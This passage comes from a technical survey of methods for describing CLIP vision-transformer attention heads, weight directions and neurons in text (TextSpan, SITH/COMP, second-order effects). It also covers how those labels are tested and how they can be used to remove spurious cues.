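| L23.H9 | a cathedral; a reptile; a seagull; a clover; space exploration |

Few heads in layer 20 have a clear list, but L20.H4 (numbers of people) does. In layer 22, more than half of the heads have one. Other lists are coherent but too vague to be useful. For example, the list for L23.H15 starts with "Resonant harmony" and "Subtle nuance".

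Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for mixed lists. The head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a clear role only in combination. A larger or different pool could test the second. The third is harder to examine with TextSpan because it analyzes one head at a time.

Even a coherent list covers only part of what a head writes. Maiorca measured the heads of five "Large" vision transformers on 80,000 ImageNet images and found that, in the late layers, the first principal component explained only about 10% of a head's variance on average. No single direction can explain more, so the top sentence probably covers a tenth of the variance or less in a typical late head. Calling L22.H6 an animal head describes its most visible theme, but ablating the head would also remove the rest of what it writes.

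This matters for Waterbirds because the same head can encode both the background, which is the spurious cue, and the type of bird, which is the correct answer. L22.H4 is a candidate for ablation because one of its sentences describes a waterfront, but its other sentences concern dogs, children and sports. L23.H9's list includes both a seagull and a cathedral. Heads like L21.H11 are easier to choose because none of their first five sentences concerns birds.

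### Searching for images with one head

Head roles also make it possible to search for images by a single property. Ordinary image search with CLIP compares whole image vectors, which mixes subject, colour, setting and everything else. Gandelsman and colleagues instead compare the contributions of one head. For a head with contribution c(I) to image I, the similarity of two images is

similarity(I, I′) = c(I) · c(I′)

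and the search returns the images with the highest similarity to a given one. The labels are not part of the calculation, but they tell the user which head to choose.

In one example, Gandelsman and colleagues start from a single image and use a colour head to retrieve pictures of black-and-white objects and a counting head to retrieve pictures of two objects. In other examples, they search by texture with L23.H12, by shape with L22.H1, by season with L22.H7 and by geolocation with L23.H6. They do not measure how often the retrieved images share the intended property.

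The similarity score uses the full contribution, including the average m that TextSpan subtracts. For a starting image I, the ranking of the other images I′ depends on (m + d(I)) · d(I′). The term m · d(I′) doesn't depend on I, so images where it is large get an advantage in every search. Subtracting m from both contributions would remove this advantage, and the similarity would then depend only on the variation that the labels describe.

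## Checking head labels and naming directions inside a head

TextSpan returns a list of sentences for every head, even heads with no coherent role, so researchers need evidence that the labels are right before ablating "the location heads". They can rebuild the image vector from the labelled directions, look at the images that best match a label, have people or language models rate the lists, or disable the labelled heads and see which tasks the model does worse on.

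### Rebuilding the image vector

In the reconstruction test by Gandelsman and colleagues, 60 sentences per head preserved most of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, and more of it than common words or random vectors did. But this doesn't show that a name like "shape" accurately describes a head.

The result of projecting onto a set of text vectors depends only on the space they span. In the TextSpan example, the three sentences have vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). A and C span the whole plane, and so do B and C. Both pairs therefore reproduce every contribution exactly and would give the same accuracy, but a reader might name the head differently after seeing B instead of A.

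Giving a head a one-word name is also a stronger claim than listing 60 sentences, because it implies that one theme accounts for most of the head's output. The reconstruction test doesn't check this, since it keeps all 60 directions whatever their themes. A head with five sentences about shapes and 55 about other things could pass as easily as one with 60 about shapes.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile and colleagues measured something closer to this claim in language models. They restricted the dictionary to words for a chosen concept, such as countries, and calculated the share of a head's variance that these words explain. One could do the same for CLIP, for example using only the colour sentences in the pool. The score would need a baseline, because a long enough list on any subject explains much of a head's variance.

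### Matching images and regions

To check a label against images, Gandelsman and colleagues took the inner product of the label's text vector with the head's contribution to each image's representation, and looked at the highest-scoring images. For three randomly chosen heads, they retrieved the top three ImageNet images for each of ten labels. In most cases, the images fitted the head's first label.

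Looking at the images that best match a direction catches labels that are plainly wrong, such as a "triangle" direction whose top images contain no triangles. However, the top few of 50,000 images are extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of what the head writes for ordinary images. A head with several roles can also pass this check for several labels. If "An image with dogs" retrieves dogs and "Serene waterfront scene" retrieves lakes, both labels are right, but it would still be wrong to call the head a dog head.

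Heat maps for a single head show which parts of an image contribute most to a labelled direction. Gandelsman and colleagues found that patches with triangles contributed most to the direction labelled "An isosceles triangle". In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu and colleagues show similar maps for a weather and environment head in a ViT-B-16, where the map for the text "Hot Summer" highlights the sun. Such maps can expose a head whose output is right but depends on the wrong evidence, such as a watermark in a photo of Paris. They are less useful for properties without a location, such as the season or the number of objects. Both papers show selected examples and don't measure how often the maps for single heads are right.

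### Rating the lists

Madasu and colleagues also proposed two scores for a model's late heads, based on ChatGPT's labels for them. The association score is the fraction of heads for which at least three of the top five sentences fit the label, as judged by hand. The entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads share a label, and it is zero if no two heads do.

*Pruning the Paradox*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, replaced the manual check with three judge models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet. A sentence counts only if all three agree that it fits, and the number of sentences that count is the head's Concept Consistency Score, from 0 to 5. The table combines the results of both papers. DataComp is another public collection of image-text pairs.

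| Model and training data | Entanglement | At least 3 of 5 fit, by hand | At least 3 of 5 fit, judge models | All 5 fit, judge models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 0.520 | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 0.541 | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
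| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 0.343 | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

In the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, 21 of the 64 late heads have a perfect score. One of them is L23.H5, which has the label "Nature" and sentences about branches, water and a meadow. L23.H0 ("Material") scores 3, and L21.H6 ("Professions") scores at most 1.

The two middle columns measure nearly the same thing, yet they differ by 20 to 60 percentage points. The judge models gave the higher figures even though they had to be unanimous. They may have been more lenient, although one of the researchers rated 100 sentences by hand and agreed closely with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Perhaps ChatGPT assigned different labels in the two studies. Whatever the reason, these percentages depend heavily on the procedure. Both papers conclude that larger models have more consistent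 heads, but by the judges' count of heads with at least three fitting sentences, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 does worse than OpenAI's two smaller models.

Vague labels raise the score. In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, eight heads have a perfect score, and their labels include "Descriptive", "Descriptions" and three instances of "Objects". Nearly every sentence in the pool describes something, so a label like "Descriptive" fits almost any of them.

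The raters see only text, so they can tell whether five sentences share a theme but not whether the head responds to that theme in images.

### Disabling the labelled heads

*Pruning the Paradox* also tests whether the heads with consistent labels matter. The researchers set the attention weights of selected heads to zero inside the network, so the results include indirect effects. On Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, disabling the 21 perfect-score heads of the LAION ViT-L-14 lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 86.5%. Disabling the three heads with a score of 0 or 1 lowered it only to 90.4%, but a smaller group would be expected to have a smaller effect. As a better control, the researchers disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen other heads. Disabling the perfect-score heads still lowered accuracy more, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

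An important head can still have the wrong label. Testing the label requires disabling the heads for one concept and checking that accuracy falls more on the matching task than on others. For location, the matching task is Country-211, in which the model predicts the country where a photograph was taken. Disabling the location heads of OpenAI's ViT-B-16 lowered accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%, while disabling heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Disabling all ten perfect-score heads lowered it to 10.7%, so the location heads account for most of that drop.

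Basile and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model Mistral-7B. They chose heads whose variance is well explained by country names and reversed the sign of their output. Reversing eight heads, under 1% of the total, clearly lowered performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country, while performance on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method, their average score for country words, lowered performance equally on both kinds of question. Without the other questions, these heads would also have looked specific to countries. Maiorca reports that in image-captioning models, suppressing a few colour heads almost eliminates colour words, and amplifying the same heads makes colour words more common.

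### How labels go wrong

If no sentence in the pool describes the property a head responds to, the result may be an obvious jumble or a convincing list about a related property, which is harder to notice. Images that match the label poorly can reveal this mistake, which rating the sentences can't do.

When a head carries several properties, retrieval won't expose this, as the example of dogs and lakes shows, but ablation on several tasks might.

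A correct label can fail an ablation test when several heads share a property. For example, disabling one colour head may change little because the others still supply information about colour. The entanglement scores suggest that heads often share properties, especially in the smaller models, where the scores are around 0.5.

Labels from ImageNet can also fail to apply to other images. In the comparison of heads across datasets, also reported in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024), the season head L22.H7 stood out on several datasets with scenery, most of all on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images of land. Satellite images probably differ more in land type than in season, so "seasons" may be a poor name for what the head does there.

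The same study included images of random noise, which are a useful control. L23.H1 was active on two digit datasets but also on the noise, so its activity on digits doesn't justify calling it a digit head.

*Pruning as a Lens* (2026) grouped the heads of ordinary vision transformers by how similarly the class token's strongest attention in each head varies across images. The last two or three layers separated from the rest on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), but the groups that individual heads fell into changed with the dataset. Some of these changes may be noise, because the groups were poorly separated (silhouette scores of 0.07 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect). For Waterbirds, it would be safer to rerun TextSpan on that dataset's images, which requires no class labels.

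### Reading and writing directions

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) labels a head's weights instead of its outputs, which avoids having to choose images. Its method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), separately labels up to 64 directions within each head, so a head with several properties doesn't need a single name.

SITH starts from a head's value-output matrix W. In ViT-L-14, W has 1,024 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64 because the head compresses each token to 64 numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits such a matrix into 64 simple parts:

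W = σ₁ v₁ u₁ᵀ + σ₂ v₂ u₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄ v₆₄ u₆₄ᵀ

For a token z, this means

W z = σ₁ (u₁ · z) v₁ + σ₂ (u₂ · z) v₂ + … + σ₆₄ (u₆₄ · z) v₆₄

Each part measures how far the token extends along a reading direction u, multiplies the result by a singular value σ, and writes that amount along a writing direction v. All directions have length 1. The reading directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the writing directions, and the parts are ordered by decreasing σ.

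For a small example, suppose a head has only two parts:

- σ₁ = 2, u₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (0, 1)
- σ₂ = 0.5, u₂ = (0, 1), v₂ = (1, 0)

For the token (3, 1), the first part writes 2 × 3 = 6 along (0, 1) and the second writes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 along (1, 0). The head's output for this token is (0.5, 6), before multiplication by the attention weight.

The last four layers of ViT-L-14 contain 64 heads and therefore 4,096 such parts. Gentile and colleagues mainly label the writing directions because these affect the image vector directly. They first fold the layer normalisation into the weights and project each writing direction into the joint space. They also subtract the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from each candidate label's vector, because CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of that space. The average image vector comes from CC12M, a set of about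 12 million captioned images. Gentile and colleagues describe the method as data-free, but it uses images once to compute this average.

### COMP

The candidate labels come from ConceptNet 5.5, a database with 1.35 million words and phrases in many languages. An algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit) approximates each direction by a weighted sum of a few of these concepts, using only positive weights. It keeps track of the residual r, the part of the direction that the chosen concepts don't yet explain, and repeats four steps:

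1. Give every remaining concept γ the score r · γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the concepts already chosen).
2. Add the concept with the highest score.
3. Recalculate the weights of all chosen concepts so that their sum comes as close as possible to the direction.
4. Subtract this sum from the direction to get the new residual.

In the examples below, COMP stops after five concepts and λ is 0.3. The first term of the score rewards reconstruction, and the second rewards coherence. In the first round, there is nothing to be coherent with, so only the first term counts. (The formula in the main text of the paper also divides the first term by the number of concepts already chosen. That would mean dividing by zero in the first round, and the pseudocode omits it.)

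Suppose λ = 0.3 and COMP has already chosen "red". The concept "telephone" has an inner product of 0.25 with the residual and a similarity of 0.1 to "red", so its score is 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.28. "Scarlet" has a smaller inner product with the residual, 0.10, but a similarity of 0.8 to "red". Its score is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.34, so COMP chooses "scarlet". With λ = 0, COMP is the same as an existing algorithm, non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, and would choose "telephone".

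COMP's coherence term favors similar concepts. TextSpan does almost the opposite, making near-repeats of a chosen sentence less likely. Five similar concepts in a COMP list are therefore partly a result of the coherence term and don't prove that the direction has only one meaning.

The positive weights also limit COMP to describing one end of the axis along v. The other end may need quite different words, and the head writes along −v when a token points away from u. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves W unchanged, so either end could have been the one described.

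### Examples of labelled directions

| Head and direction | COMP's five concepts |
|---|---|
| L23.H8, first | pink red; red telephone; red and white factors; scarlet reds; red background |
| L22.H7, first | late december; winterwear; barren trees in winter; winter buds; winter in valley |
| L21.H11, fourth | ocean beach; surf culture; sandiego; catalina island; southern california |
| L20.H4, first | two girls; doublepack; two combatants; comedy duos; two credit cards |
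| L23.H0, second | embroidered into cloth with sewing; suede leather; goatskins; fruit leather; soft leather |

"Pink red" has a weight of 0.31 in the first list, about twice the weight of each of the other concepts. The next four writing directions of L23.H8 are purple, blue, orange, and a mixture of yellow and blue, so one could remove red from this head without removing the other colours.

The directions also help to interpret some of the TextSpan lists. The sentences for L20.H4 are mostly about numbers of people, but "doublepack" and "two credit cards" suggest that the head's first direction is about pairs of anything. The list for L23.H0 ranges from wood carving to food, and only three of its five sentences fit the label "Material". The head's strongest directions concern leather, steel, paper and wax, which supports the label. For L23.H11, TextSpan gives two letters, "Serendipitous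 discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". The head's main directions under SITH are letters, and many of the matching images have watermarks containing those letters.

Some heads still look mixed when a second method labels them. TextSpan's sentences for L22.H3 are about legs, clothing and a table. SITH, which uses a different pool and no ImageNet activations, also finds clothing, body parts and tables, so this head seems to combine these topics, even though the combination is odd.

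The concepts need some interpretation. The list for a yellow reading direction of L23.H8 includes "yellow press" and "yellow fever", although neither is a yellow thing one could photograph. The text encoder presumably places them near yellow because they contain the word. It's also unclear why the first part of this head reads a yellowish green and writes red.

### Testing the direction labels

Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts, and had GPT-5-mini rate each list's coherence from 1 to 5. They compared COMP with two alternatives on lists of 5 to 50 concepts, and COMP offered the best compromise between fidelity and coherence. One alternative, taking the concepts most similar to the direction, gave coherent lists but poor fidelity, and longer lists barely helped. The other, non-negative orthogonal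 matching pursuit, had high fidelity, but its lists were less coherent even with five concepts.

Replacing all the writing directions in layer 23 with their reconstructions barely changed accuracy on four classification datasets. As with TextSpan, this shows that the concepts together preserve useful information, but it doesn't show that each label is right.

To compare SITH with TextSpan, Gentile and colleagues took each direction and retrieved the CC12M images whose class token in that layer was most similar to the direction. A judge model then rated from 0 to 2 how well a collage of four images matched the direction's concepts. SITH scored higher than TextSpan in each of the last four layers, with its best result in the last one. TextSpan still scored lower when it used ConceptNet, so the larger pool of concepts doesn't explain the difference.

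This test has two weaknesses. The judge is told to accept symbolic and indirect connections and to "be imaginative", and two matching images out of four are enough for the top score. More importantly, the class token contains the output of all earlier heads, so an image can score highly for a direction even if the head in question wrote nothing along it. The test therefore checks whether the name fits the direction, but not whether the head uses that direction for those images.

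Gentile and colleagues checked the labels more directly by changing the weights. They rescaled the singular values according to how well each direction's concepts matched a classification task. Accuracy rose by 1.0 percentage point on a dataset of flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft, while random rescaling lowered it slightly. Removing directions with background labels also gave a higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than removing whole heads. But suppressing directions with labels such as violence or nudity had little effect. The model returned the corresponding safe image in its top ten results for 29.5% of unsafe text queries, up from 29.3%.

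Fine-tuning can test the labels because we know roughly what they should be. After training the model further on flowers, pets or birds, Gentile and colleagues applied SITH to the change in each value-output matrix. Most of the resulting directions had labels related to the new subject, such as "alpine flowers" or "english bulldog". The criterion was lenient. For flowers, a direction passed if just one of its five concepts was about nature in general. It would help to know how many directions pass without any training on flowers.

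### What the weights leave out

None of the three algorithms reconstructed every direction well, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues suspect that the poorly reconstructed directions contain information that doesn't correspond to any human concept. Dividing a model into smaller parts also doesn't guarantee that each part has a single meaning. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) examines pairs of one neuron and one attention head in CLIP models with a different kind of image encoder, and finds that some pairs still respond to several unrelated things.

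Labels are also less reliable further from the output, with fidelity and coherence declining from layer 23 back to layer 20. Earlier layers may encode simpler visual features, for which ConceptNet has few words. The projection into the joint space also fits the final class token best, and later layers can change how the network represents information. This mismatch probably also explains why reading directions have slightly lower fidelity than writing directions.

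Finally, the weights don't show how often a head uses a direction. For a whole image, the amount that a head writes along direction j is

σⱼ × Σᵢ α(i) (uⱼ · z(i))

where α(i) is the attention weight for token i. SITH knows only σⱼ and uⱼ. In the two-part example above, the first part has the larger singular value, but for the token (0.1, 8) it writes only 0.2, while the second writes 4. If most tokens look like this, the direction that SITH ranks first hardly matters. To find out, one has to run images through the model and record these amounts, and the answer then depends on the choice of images again.

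## Describing neurons by their effect through later attention heads

Researchers described CLIP's neurons in words before they described its attention heads. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons, which they called multimodal, respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. One responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character and to the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had described similar cells in the human brain in 2005, including one that responded to the actress Halle Berry.

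The CLIP models in that study use a ResNet image encoder, which is built from layers of local filters instead of attention blocks. Goh and colleagues inspected 50 neurons from the last of these layers and judged 76% interpretable. They found another 18% polysemantic, with several unrelated meanings each, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%.

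Many things that CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that the team found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often identify photographs taken there. Most people the models recognise also lack a dedicated neuron, and a combination of neurons represents them.

### Labels from activating images

Goh and colleagues labelled neurons by hand after looking at hundreds of inputs that activate each one. These included images from a dataset, artificial images optimised to activate the neuron, and images of written English words. CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method by Oikarinen and Weng, replaces the human judgement with CLIP. It records a neuron's activation on a large set of images and has CLIP score each image against a list of words. The label is the word that fits the images that activate the neuron most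 much better than it fits images in general.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to four vision transformers, including one from CLIP, using 113,305 images and 20,000 common words. They labelled the 768 outputs of each MLP block, not its hidden neurons. Colours dominated the labels in the first layers, while objects, animals and plants became common in the last ones. To exclude unreliable labels, they kept only units with an above-average score, which left about 309 of 768 per layer in CLIP. This caution seems justified, since in a user study by Oikarinen and Weng that they cite, around 55–80% of the descriptions fitted and 20–30% of neurons had no simple label.

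The images that activate a neuron most are extreme cases, as they are for heads. To address this for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images spread over its whole range of activation. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

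Even a complete description of the inputs that activate a neuron leaves out what the neuron does to the image vector. A neuron that responds to snow might move the vector towards "winter", away from "beach", or hardly at all if no later head attends to the snowy patches. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that in language models, descriptions based on activating inputs failed to capture the effect on the output. Descriptions based on the output captured it better, and combining both kinds gave the best results overall.

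### Two measures that miss the effect

The simplest measure of a neuron's effect on the output is its direct effect. If w is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to a token and p(0) is its activation on the class token, the direct effect is p(0) · P w. The direct effect leaves out what the neuron adds to the image patches. It also varies little between images, as the ablation of the MLP blocks showed.

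The indirect effect is hard to interpret because of self-repair. Many neurons encode the same concept, so a small change in the output could mean that the neuron does little or that other neurons compensate for it.

### The second-order effect

To avoid both problems, Gandelsman and colleagues follow what a neuron writes through the later attention heads and from there straight to the output. Suppose the neuron is in layer l and has activation p(i) on token i. It adds p(i) w to that token. A head h in a later layer l′ gives the token the attention weight α(i, l′, h) and multiplies it by its value-output matrix W(l′, h). Of what this head adds to the image vector, the share that comes from the neuron by way of token i is

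P · α(i, l′, h) · W(l′, h) · p(i) w

The second-order effect φ is the sum of these shares over all tokens and all later heads. Since p(i) and α are just numbers, the sum can be rearranged:

φ = Σ s(l′, h) · g(l′, h), summed over the later heads

s(l′, h) = Σᵢ p(i) α(i, l′, h)

g(l′, h) = P W(l′, h) w

The number s depends on the image and is large if the neuron is active on the tokens that the head attends to. The vector g is fixed by the weights and gives the direction in which that head sends the neuron's output. The main experiments use OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A neuron in layer 9 is followed by the 24 heads of layers 10 and 11, so its effect is always a weighted sum of the same 24 vectors.

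Consider a neuron with two later heads, A and B, and an image with only three tokens:

| Token | Activation | Attention weight, head A | Attention weight, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Patch 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Patch 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For head A, s is 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3, and for head B, it is 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If g is (1, 0.2) for head A and (0.8, 0.6) for head B, the second-order effect is 1.3 × (1, 0.2) + 0.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.62, 0.50). If both heads attended only to the class token, the effect would be zero, no matter how strongly the neuron responded to the patches.

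Gandelsman and colleagues handle layer normalisation as they did for heads.

A neuron's second-order effect is part of the contributions of several later attention heads, not an additional term, because those heads compute their contributions from tokens that already contain the neuron's output. Averaging out a "beach" neuron and averaging out a location head would therefore remove some of the same information.

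The measure also ignores any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend, because it holds the attention weights at their measured values. It leaves out any influence on later neurons and any route that passes through two heads in succession. Neurons in the last layer have no second-order effect because no attention block follows them.

### How these effects behave in ViT-B-32

Gandelsman and colleagues computed each neuron's average effect on about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then replaced the effects of a whole layer of neurons with these averages. Accuracy fell most for layers 8, 9 and 10. These come right before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, which are 9 to 11 in this model. In layer 9, the earlier example of self-repair, the two measures differ not only in accuracy but also in how much of a neuron's effect varies along a single direction:

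| Measure for layer 9 | ImageNet accuracy after mean-ablation | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order effect | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The larger drop in accuracy is not strong evidence for the new measure by itself, because a method that prevents later layers from compensating will tend to find larger effects. The right-hand column matters more for labelling because it shows that almost half of the variation in a neuron's second-order effect lies along one direction, which is a natural candidate to describe in words. The indirect effect has no such dominant direction.

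Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that a neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images. Accuracy barely changed when they kept the effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on all others. Replacing it with its average on just the 100 images where it was largest reduced accuracy significantly.

They then approximated the effect of each neuron on image x as

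φ(x) ≈ b + k(x) r

where b is the average effect, r is the neuron's main direction and k(x) is a number for each image. The direction r is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation lowered accuracy by a negligible amount. That is surprising if the main direction explains only 48.2% of the variance. Perhaps much of the remainder cancels out over thousands of neurons, or it has little to do with ImageNet's classes. The approximation works less well in CLIP models with a ResNet, where one direction per neuron costs about four points of accuracy and one per pair of neuron and head costs none, according to *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*.

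The results for a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION data followed the same pattern, but the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

### From a direction to words

To label a neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues express its direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁ t₁ + γ₂ t₂ + … + γₘ tₘ

They use orthogonal matching pursuit and, unlike in COMP, the weights can be negative. They test three pools of candidate texts, which are the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes.

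A negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron opposes a concept. Suppose the direction is (1, 0), the vector for "tent" is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for "mountain" is (0, 1). Then

(1, 0) = 1.25 × (0.8, 0.6) − 0.75 × (0, 1)

"Mountain" gets a weight of −0.75 even though the direction is perpendicular to it. The weight only cancels the mountain-related part of "tent".

The table shows the four leading texts for five neurons in layer 9, with the descriptions shortened. Each full list has 128 texts.

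| Neuron | From the image descriptions | From the common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | + falling snowflakes; + a person in extreme weather; − a bucket on a construction site; + a holiday service | + snowy; + frost; + closings; + advent |
| 600 | + a wiry, weather-resistant coat; + a sleeping bag; + a camper towing bicycles; + a Border Terrier jumping | + tents; + svalbard; + miles; − mountainous |
| 974 | − a race; − a running dog; − a fishing competition; + a hammerhead shark | + runners; + races; − dolphin; + expiration |
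| 1517 | + a chair with a foot pedal; − a dog breed's intelligence; − snow-capped mountains; + graffiti on a train | + bus; − filings; − percussion; + wheelchairs |
| 2914 | + a stretch limousine; + a pinstriped suit; + a celebrity caricature; + a Bullmastiff's neck folds | + motorhome; + yacht; + cirrus; + cabriolet |

Neuron 4 is clearly about snow and winter, and even "closings" fits, since it could refer to schools closing in bad weather. Neuron 600 combines camping with terriers. Gandelsman and colleagues present neuron 2914 as an example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts, in this case cars and boats. But a limousine, a yacht, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity could also share the theme of luxury, so whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on how broadly one defines a concept.

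Some entries probably reflect the text pool more than the neuron. For neuron 2914, the Bullmastiff has no counterpart among the common words, and the image descriptions mention dogs often because more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. For neuron 974, races have a negative weight in one list and a positive weight in the other, and the sign for sea animals also flips. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the two lists may describe opposite ends of the same axis.

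Gandelsman and colleagues tested lists of 4 to 128 texts by replacing the directions of all neurons in layer 9 with their reconstructions from the texts. Accuracy rose with the length of the list and came close to the original with 128 texts per neuron. Image descriptions did better than single words in short lists, but not in long ones. Long lists are a weak test of the wording, as they are with TextSpan. Here, 128 vectors picked from tens of thousands can approximate most directions in a 512-dimensional space fairly well. The comparison also lacks the random-vector control that the same researchers had used for heads.

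### Testing the labels

For the neurons in the table above, the descriptions matched the ten images on which each neuron had its largest effect. The top 50 images also showed concepts that the four leading texts don't mention. This evidence is qualitative and covers only a few neurons.

Gandelsman and colleagues also combined the word lists of many neurons to describe a single image. They took the neurons with an unusually large effect on that image and added up each word's weights in their lists, counting neurons with a larger effect more heavily. The top words related to the objects in the picture and their surroundings. Each top word came from only one or two of the 29 to 59 active neurons, so the best description seems to come from a few specific neurons.

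A harder test uses the labels to predict mistakes. If a neuron's direction contains both "elephant" and "dog", an elephant in the background should push an image of a cat towards "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that most affect the choice between two classes, and collected the words with the greatest weight in those neurons' lists. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined these words with the correct class, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. The researchers removed pictures that lacked the correct object or showed an object of the other class. The table gives the number of misclassified images out of 100, averaged over three runs.

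| Object and wrong class | Second-order labels | Indirect-effect labels | Words similar to the wrong class | Labels of random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse as automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog as deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird as frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship as truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship as automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The second-order labels led to the most mistakes on all five tasks, with an average of 9.7 per 100 images. The most informative comparison is with similar words, which come from the text encoder alone and caused 2.1 mistakes on average. The neuron labels therefore contain information about CLIP's errors that the text vectors don't. The margins are uncertain for some pairs. For birds and frogs, the results were 8.0 ± 4.5 and 5.0 ± 2.9. CLIP classified about 90% of the images correctly, so an overlap between two concepts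 in a neuron's list makes a mistake more likely but usually doesn't cause one. Other neurons may counteract the one with the misleading concept.

In the segmentation test, Gandelsman and colleagues picked the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest inner product, in absolute value, with the vector of the class name. They averaged these neurons' activation maps and marked everything above a threshold as the object. The method labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the token contributions. This result supports the directions but doesn't test the text descriptions, because the method compares r with the class name and never uses the lists of texts.

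### How neuron labels differ from head labels

A person can read the labels of all 64 late heads in ViT-L-14, but layers 8 to 10 of the smaller ViT-B-32 alone have 9,216 neurons. That is too many lists to read, so in practice one starts from a word or a pair of classes and uses a program to find the relevant neurons.

A neuron is also far more selective than a head. Its effect stays near its average for almost all images, while a head writes something for every image. One direction describes a typical neuron much better than a typical head. The first principal component explained about 10% of a head's variance in the late layers that Maiorca measured, compared with 48.2% for neurons in layer 9 of a different model.

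One direction can still have several meanings. A neuron that writes towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet" does so whichever is in the picture, so its output doesn't distinguish them. A head can write different directions for different images, which is why SITH can remove red from a colour head and leave blue in place. Neuron labels are therefore well suited to finding specific objects and predicting confusions between them, while head labels are more useful for broad properties such as location or texture.

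### Removing spurious cues with neurons

Nobody seems to have reduced CLIP's reliance on a spurious cue by ablating neurons chosen for their text labels. In principle, one could search the neurons' text descriptions for words about water and forests, then replace the second-order effects of the matching neurons with their averages. This would be laborious because many neurons probably carry some information about the background. Averaging out a polysemantic neuron that combines beaches with ducks would also remove information that helps identify the duck.

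In the closest experiment, from *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) chose units in ViT-B-32 by their activations. They looked for units that were more active when the cue was present, set them to zero and let the change propagate through the later layers. These units appear to be single entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 22.43% whichever layer they tried, the same as the unaltered model's, so the search probably found no set of units worth removing.

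Joseph and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here 49,152 features for a vector of 768 numbers. They raised worst-group accuracy to 24.61% by removing background features, or to 36.6% when they let other groups lose up to four points in the tests used to choose those features. The method needs images labeled by background, which would be unnecessary if the features had text labels.

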